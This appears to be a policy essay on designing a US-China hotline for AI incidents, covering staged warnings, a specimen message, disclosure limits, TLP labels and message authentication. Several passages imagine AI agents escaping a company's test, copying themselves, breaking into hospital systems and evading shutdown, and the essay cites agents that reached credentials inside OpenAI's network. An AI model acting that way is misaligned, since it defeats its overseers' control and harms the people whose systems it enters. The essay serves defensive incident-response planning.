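An official writing to warn another government often won't know whether a criminal or a runaway AI system caused the incident. The channel between the United States and China will probably have to handle both kinds. On 21 September 2026, the day after his talks with He Lifeng, Bessent told CNBC that he wanted the two sides to agree on the leading dangers of AI. He gave "uncontrollable agents" and non-state actors as examples, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. This is the clearest public sign that he wants the talks to cover loss of control as well as misuse.

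### A report in three stages

Finding out why an AI system failed can take weeks, according to In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Its guide to incident response therefore advises organisations to write a short-term containment plan before they deploy a system, so that staff know how to handle a failure while its cause is still unclear. Governments can likewise report an incident in stages, sending urgent information first and uncertain details, such as the cause, once they are established.

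| | First warning | Update | Technical account |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Within hours | Within a day, then whenever something important changes | Within a few months |
| What it needs | Observed effects, times, systems at risk, a protective step, a contact | Best guess at the cause, results of attempts at containment, requests for help | Sequence of events, safeguards that failed, chance of recurrence, repairs |
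| What the sender may not know | Cause, model, operator, motive, full damage | Motive, a suspect's identity, number of copies still running | Anything lost with missing records |
| Who should receive it | National contact point, then the defenders of networks at risk | Technical teams, and police if a crime is likely | AI safety institutes and regulators, then developers in a shorter version |

Leaders' offices should also get the first warning if the event could look like a military attack.

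Senders should mark each answer as confirmed, suspected, not known or withheld. A government that writes "not known" about something it knows is lying, and the other side may find out. Writing "withheld" reveals that there is a secret, but it keeps the sender's other answers believable.

"We have found no evidence" is a risky phrase in an early report. OpenAI used it in an email to Services Australia about login credentials that the model had in fact reached. If OpenAI had written "We have not finished checking", the agency would have had a reason to change its passwords at once.

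Each update should repeat the main facts and mark what has changed, so that an officer who has just come on shift needs to read only the latest message. It should also report whether the protective steps worked. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* notes that US nuclear plants must report this during an emergency. If disconnecting a machine failed to stop an agent in one country, hospitals in the next country need to know that as urgently as they needed the original warning.

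The technical account is for learning from the incident, and works best when it doesn't assign blame, as in aviation. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose that the two governments consult and review each incident afterwards. Their model is the talks between the American and Chinese militaries on safety at sea.

Governments probably cannot force each other to disclose much at this stage. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI safety, distinguishes incident reporting, which is a formal notice triggered by a specific event, from information sharing, which is continuous and depends on relationships. A deadline can produce a first warning, but a detailed account of a failure depends more on whether the sender expects something useful in return.

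### What misuse and loss of control each require

Suppose an AI agent is signing in to hospital appointment systems in Ohio and trying to reach hospitals in Chengdu, China. If a gang is directing it from accounts with a Chinese company, China can help most by closing the accounts and preserving records. If the agent has escaped from a company's test, Chinese engineers need to know where else it may be running and whether anyone can still switch it off. These needs begin to differ at the update.

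| Question | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is acting? | The attackers' accounts and the model behind them | The model, its version and the software that lets it act |
| Where is it working from? | Servers, addresses and stolen access keys | Every machine where a copy may be running |
| What is at risk? | Known targets and what they have in common | Whatever its passwords, permissions and money let it reach |
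| Which ability matters? | The one the attackers abused, such as finding software flaws | The same, plus the task it was doing when it exceeded its instructions |
| What would end it? | Closing the accounts and finding the attackers | Stopping every copy; the sender should list the commands it has tried |
| What help does the sender want? | Preserved logs and closed accounts | Servers shut down, a search for copies, specialists |

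The answer about stopping the agent should describe what people did and what happened next. "The company cancelled the agent's access at 14:00 and the activity continued at 14:20" is more useful to an engineer than "the agent is out of control". It also avoids an argument about what "out of control" means and allows for the possibility that someone has restarted the agent.

The form should have room for answers about both misuse and loss of control, since an extortionist may lose control of his AI agent. Police could then trace his accounts while engineers searched for copies of the agent.

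Some senders will be unable to answer most of these questions. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines China learning that an AI system from a third country is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China would lack the developer's records and some of the victims' records. It could still tell Washington which markets and kinds of system were involved, and American exchanges could start looking.

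### A specimen first warning

In the Ohio case, the US contact point might send its Chinese counterpart this message:

> This is Warning 1, sent on 14 March at 03:40 UTC and marked TLP:AMBER. This is not a drill. We have observed that, since about 01:15 UTC, a program has been signing in to appointment systems at three hospitals in Ohio with stolen passwords. It has altered some records and has also tried to connect to two hospital networks in Chengdu. We know of no injuries. A list of the addresses it uses follows in plain text. We suspect the program is an AI agent because when a command fails, it writes a new one within seconds. We do not know which model it uses, who runs it, whether anyone is directing it, or whether anyone can stop it. We suggest replacing passwords for remote access, disconnecting affected machines, and keeping all logs. Please confirm receipt and tell us by 05:40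 UTC whether you see the same activity. You may pass this to hospitals and network defenders, but please do not publish it. We will send the next update at 07:40 UTC, even if we have learned nothing new. You can reach the duty officer on the agreed number.

Every sentence in the message would remain true whether the agent belonged to a gang or came from a company's test. Officials could check for this before sending a warning. "Hackers are attacking our hospitals" and "An AI system has escaped" would both fail. Because the message accuses nobody, a Chinese duty officer could confirm receipt without first asking a minister for China's position.

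In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh also want the channel to carry technical facts and leave out attribution and intelligence. They suggest basing a shared template on existing work such as the OECD's reporting framework. That framework would work better for the technical account than for the first warning, which an official has to complete in a few minutes.

The governments should agree on the fixed words in both languages beforehand. "Suspected" and "not known" matter because a translator working at night might make a suspicion sound like a finding. "Loss of control" is harder to agree on. Elmgren and Koh report that Xi has highlighted "technological loss of control" as a concern, but it is unclear whether Chinese officials would use the phrase for an agent that someone can still switch off. The specimen therefore does not use the term.

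### What the details can give away

Some details would teach readers how to do harm. If a model has helped someone make a pathogen easier to spread, foreign health officials need to know the pathogen and the region but not the steps. If a trick gets a model past its safeguards, other developers may need a description of it to test their own models, but a hospital does not.

Security holes are harder to leave out. Suppose the agent in Ohio gets in through a flaw in a remote-access program, and the maker has not yet fixed it. Naming the program would let the hospitals in Chengdu disconnect it, but would also show Chinese intelligence where to look for a way into American hospitals. Washington could name the program and advise disconnecting it, but withhold the description of the flaw until a fix is available. The name alone would still help a skilled attacker, so Washington should warn American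 hospitals no later than foreign ones.

Trade secrets matter mostly in the later reports. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) proposes three tiers of information for government AI safety institutes to share with foreign partners: what to share by default, what to assess case by case, and what requires a strong trusting relationship. It warns that sharing too much can leak capabilities and damage relations with industry. A company that learned a foreign government had been given its training methods would probably tell its own government less next time.

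The proposal is for institutes that already cooperate. In a channel between rivals, the default tier could still include a report that an agent has entered a hospital's systems, and it might be worth deciding case by case whether to disclose which safeguard failed. Sharing details of how the company trained the model would require more trust than Washington and Beijing have in each other.

A warning can also expose an intelligence source without mentioning one. If American spies had learned of the agent by reading a Chinese company's internal messages, a warning sent an hour after the company's engineers first discussed the problem would suggest that someone was reading them. Officials could look for the same facts in a hospital's logs and cite those instead. That takes time, and they may occasionally have to choose between protecting the source and protecting patients.

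Prosecutors worry that a suspect who hears of the warning may destroy evidence, and that an official statement naming him could make a fair trial harder. The first warning doesn't need to name him. In-Q-Tel wants organisations to decide in advance when to watch an intruder, when to intervene, and how to keep a chain of custody (a record of everyone who has handled the evidence). Police can then keep the originals and send copies abroad.

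### Disclosure limits and the Traffic Light Protocol

Senders can avoid many of these harms by leaving out any detail that would not change what the recipient does next. The Chengdu hospitals need the addresses and the advice about passwords, but they need the model's name only if it would help them find the agent.

For later reports, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests removing names, combining information from several incidents and controlling who can see it. Combining incidents would protect a company better than removing its name. For example, readers can learn from "Four intrusions this year began with passwords left in test environments" without finding out which company made the mistake.

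The two governments could also promise to use each other's warnings only to protect people and systems. Washington would not cite a Chinese warning to justify tighter export controls, and neither government would quote the other's warnings in a speech. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects to treating the AI dialogue like an arms control negotiation over limits on models. That approach would be especially bad for warnings, since a government would admit fewer failures if each admission became an argument for restricting its own companies.

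Security teams mark sensitive messages with one of the four labels in the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. The protocol comes from FIRST, an international association of such teams, and its current version dates from August 2022.

| Label | Who may see the message | Possible use in an AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | A suspect's account or an unrepaired flaw |
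| TLP:AMBER | People who need it in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | A first warning |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community | Advice to hospitals and developers after a repair |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Published lessons |

The sender may add restrictions, and a recipient who wants to share the message more widely must get the sender's explicit permission. In an emergency, that could delay the response by hours. A Chinese duty officer who received the Ohio warning marked TLP:RED could read it but not send it to Chengdu. Even TLP:AMBER leaves some doubt about whether a hospital is a "client" of the contact point. The specimen therefore explicitly allows sharing with hospitals and network defenders.

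INCIBE's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the protocol as a way to share sensitive but unclassified information, so it was not designed to guard state secrets. Nothing compels a foreign government to respect the labels. Security teams have a practical reason to do so, because a team that leaks may stop receiving warnings. The same reason might lead Washington and Beijing to respect the labels on routine notices, but it is much weaker when a notice describes a flaw that gives access to a valuable network. The recipient could exploit the flaw in secret, and the sender might never learn why its network had failed.

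Officials should therefore assume that the other state's intelligence services will read everything they send. The labels are still useful because they can keep a warning off public websites, where criminals would see it, until hospitals have changed their passwords.

### Checking who sent a message

In 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted at least three foreign ministers, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Calling Trump Officials Using an AI Clone*. Leaders have taken hoax calls for years, and *Playing Telephone*, the Institute for Security and Technology's database of such calls, warns that casual habits such as relying on WhatsApp are not secure enough.

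A forged warning could lead a hospital to disconnect machines that its patients need, and a forged all-clear could lead it to reconnect them too soon. A familiar voice or face should therefore never be enough to prove who is calling. The FBI (2025) advises families to agree on a secret word so that they can recognise each other. Governments can do something similar with more care:

1. Staff exchange encryption keys in person, before any crisis. A message that opens with the right key then almost certainly came from someone with access to the sender's equipment.
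2. The recipient calls back by a different route, using a number from a list the governments agreed on earlier, not one in the message.
3. A second officer in the sending country confirms the reference number and the main request.

*Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025) proposes adding biometric checks, such as fingerprint or iris scans, on the sender's device. It rates iris scans high for security and low for risk of misuse, but voiceprints only medium for security and high for risk of misuse, which fits the Rubio case. Rival governments may not want to give each other their officials' biometric data, though, and an official cannot replace a stolen fingerprint the way they could a password or a physical security key.

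These checks should not delay harmless precautions. Staff in Chengdu can search their logs as soon as the message arrives and replace passwords once the key matches. They can wait for the call-back before they disconnect anything important, unless they themselves see the agent at work.

### Keeping the line working

CATALINK, a proposed emergency line for the leaders of nuclear-armed states, shows how a channel could survive the loss of ordinary networks. It would supplement existing hotlines. *Last Chance* (Nautilus Institute, Stanley Center for Peace and Security, and Technology for Global Security, 2020) describes the proposal most fully.

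Each user would have a "Puck", a small computer that encrypts short messages and does very little else, so it has fewer parts where malicious code could be hidden. The design would be public down to the processor, so China could have its own Pucks made in a factory it trusted instead of accepting American ones. Users would exchange keys in person, and each sender could choose its own encryption method.

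The Puck would pass the encrypted message to a separate network, which could use satellites, fibre-optic lines, radio or the commercial internet, depending on what still worked. The sender would get a receipt only after the recipient's Puck had decrypted the message. The process would take about ten minutes at best, including a first translation. Users could shorten it by agreeing on and translating messages in advance.

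The network would probably be a mesh, in which devices relay each other's data and route around any that fail. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025) reports on a November 2024 workshop where participants recalled that emergency workers had used such networks in lower Manhattan after the September 11 attacks. But CATALINK itself has not been tested in a crisis. It was still a concept at the time of the workshop, which recommended asking Russian and Chinese engineers, among others, for their views on the design.

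An AI incident channel could adopt the keys, receipts and prepared messages without the costly protection against nuclear explosions, because satellites and telephone exchanges will still work during most AI incidents. The more likely problem is an agent inside the network that officials use every day, as OpenAI's agents were inside the company's own network. The agent might read or change the responders' emails. Each contact point should therefore have a device that never connects to the office network, and at least two routes abroad that do not depend on the same telephone or cloud company.

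AI can help staff handle messages faster. Steins reports that the US risk reduction centre has been working on AI tools for translation and threat monitoring. A person who reads both languages should still compare an urgent translation with the original, and no program should be able to send a warning or answer one by itself.

Better equipment will not fix every failure in a crisis line. The Institute for Security and Technology's *To the Point of Failure* (2022) sorts these failures into operational, accidental, adversarial and institutional ones. Elmgren and Koh report that the telephone link between the American and Chinese defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. That problem looks institutional, and a spare satellite would not shorten the wait.

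Drills can expose such problems. The two governments could switch off the main route without telling the duty officers, send a message with the wrong key to see whether anyone accepts it, and measure how long a warning takes to reach a hospital. Practice messages need an agreed marking so that nobody mistakes one for a real emergency.

### What a rival could learn or fake

The strongest objection to the channel is that it would help a rival even if it worked perfectly. A notice that an agent escaped by combining several unknown software flaws shows that its developer has a model that can do this. The Ohio warning shows which hospitals are vulnerable and how quickly American defenders noticed. A rival may learn little from one notice, but several years of them could give it a good picture of the sender's most capable models and weakest defences.

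A government could also lie. It might send a false alarm to see how the other side's defenders react, or claim to have contained an agent that it was still using. Authentication would show which office sent the message, but not whether it was true.

Relations between Washington and Beijing give both sides reason to expect this. In November, Bessent planned to discuss a direct line for AI emergencies with He Lifeng in Shenzhen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). One official told the newspaper that Bessent would also use the meetings to raise suspected Chinese espionage aimed at Nvidia, the AI chip maker. China's foreign ministry had called the spying accusations groundless, The Straits Times reported.

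Even honest use of a working line can end badly. American and Russian forces in Syria had a line for keeping out of each other's way, and according to Steins, Russia began to use it for ambiguous threats. Russia then told the Americans to leave a position before an attack. The Americans received the message and answered that they were staying. Russia received the answer but misread their intentions, and the attack went ahead and caused dozens of Russian casualties.

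A first warning reveals little when the event has already reached the recipient. Hospitals in Chengdu have their own record of the agent's attempts to connect, so they mainly learn from the warning what to look for. The sender reveals more when the recipient hasn't noticed the event, as Australia hadn't in the Medicare case. But the recipient might find the traces later anyway, and an unexplained intrusion looks more like an attack.

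Recipients also do not have to take a warning on trust. Chinese defenders could check for themselves:

- whether the listed addresses appear in their logs at the stated times;
- whether the sign-ins stop when they replace the passwords;
- whether the activity ends when Washington says the agent's operator has shut it down;
- whether Chinese companies or other governments have seen the same pattern.

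They could not easily check who had instructed the agent or whether its developer had stopped every copy. Some checks would also be inconclusive. The agent may not have reached Chengdu yet, so an empty log would not prove that the warning was false. If activity stops at the announced time, the operator may have shut the agent down, or an attacker may have paused it.

A recipient can still act sensibly on a warning it doubts. Suppose a protective step costs *k* and would prevent a loss of *h* if the warning is true. The step is worth taking if the probability of a true warning is greater than *k*/*h*. With invented values, replacing passwords might cost 1 and prevent a loss of 50, so it is worth doing at any probability above 2 per cent. Disconnecting the hospitals for a day might cost 20 to prevent the same loss, which raises the threshold to 40 per cent. A government that thought only one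 in ten of its rival's warnings was true should still replace the passwords, but should look for confirmation before it disconnects anything.

This works only if the step itself is safe. Recipients should follow their own engineers' instructions and never install software that arrives with a warning. The sender can help by including at least one fact the recipient can check and one precaution that would do little damage if the warning were wrong.

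The reply is weaker for messages that ask the recipient to hold back, such as "This agent is ours, nobody is directing it, please do not retaliate." The recipient could not verify those claims in an hour. Ruhl describes a case from 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the senior US military officer, reportedly promised his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if an attack was coming. China had no way to check the promise, yet Ruhl counts it among the cases where a hotline appears to have reduced tension. He acknowledges that most such calls are secret and that nobody can know what would have happened without them. A government might wait because of a request to hold back, but it should not lower its defences.

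Elmgren and Koh would not use the channel for clearly hostile incidents attributed to a state. That would keep many accusations out of it, but a government could still present its own attack as a malfunction.

A record of accurate warnings makes the next one easier to believe, which also makes a lie more useful to the sender. After twenty honest notices, a duty officer may check the twenty-first less carefully. Contact points should keep searching their logs and calling back however good the sender's record is, especially during a crisis over Taiwan, when a false message could do the most damage.
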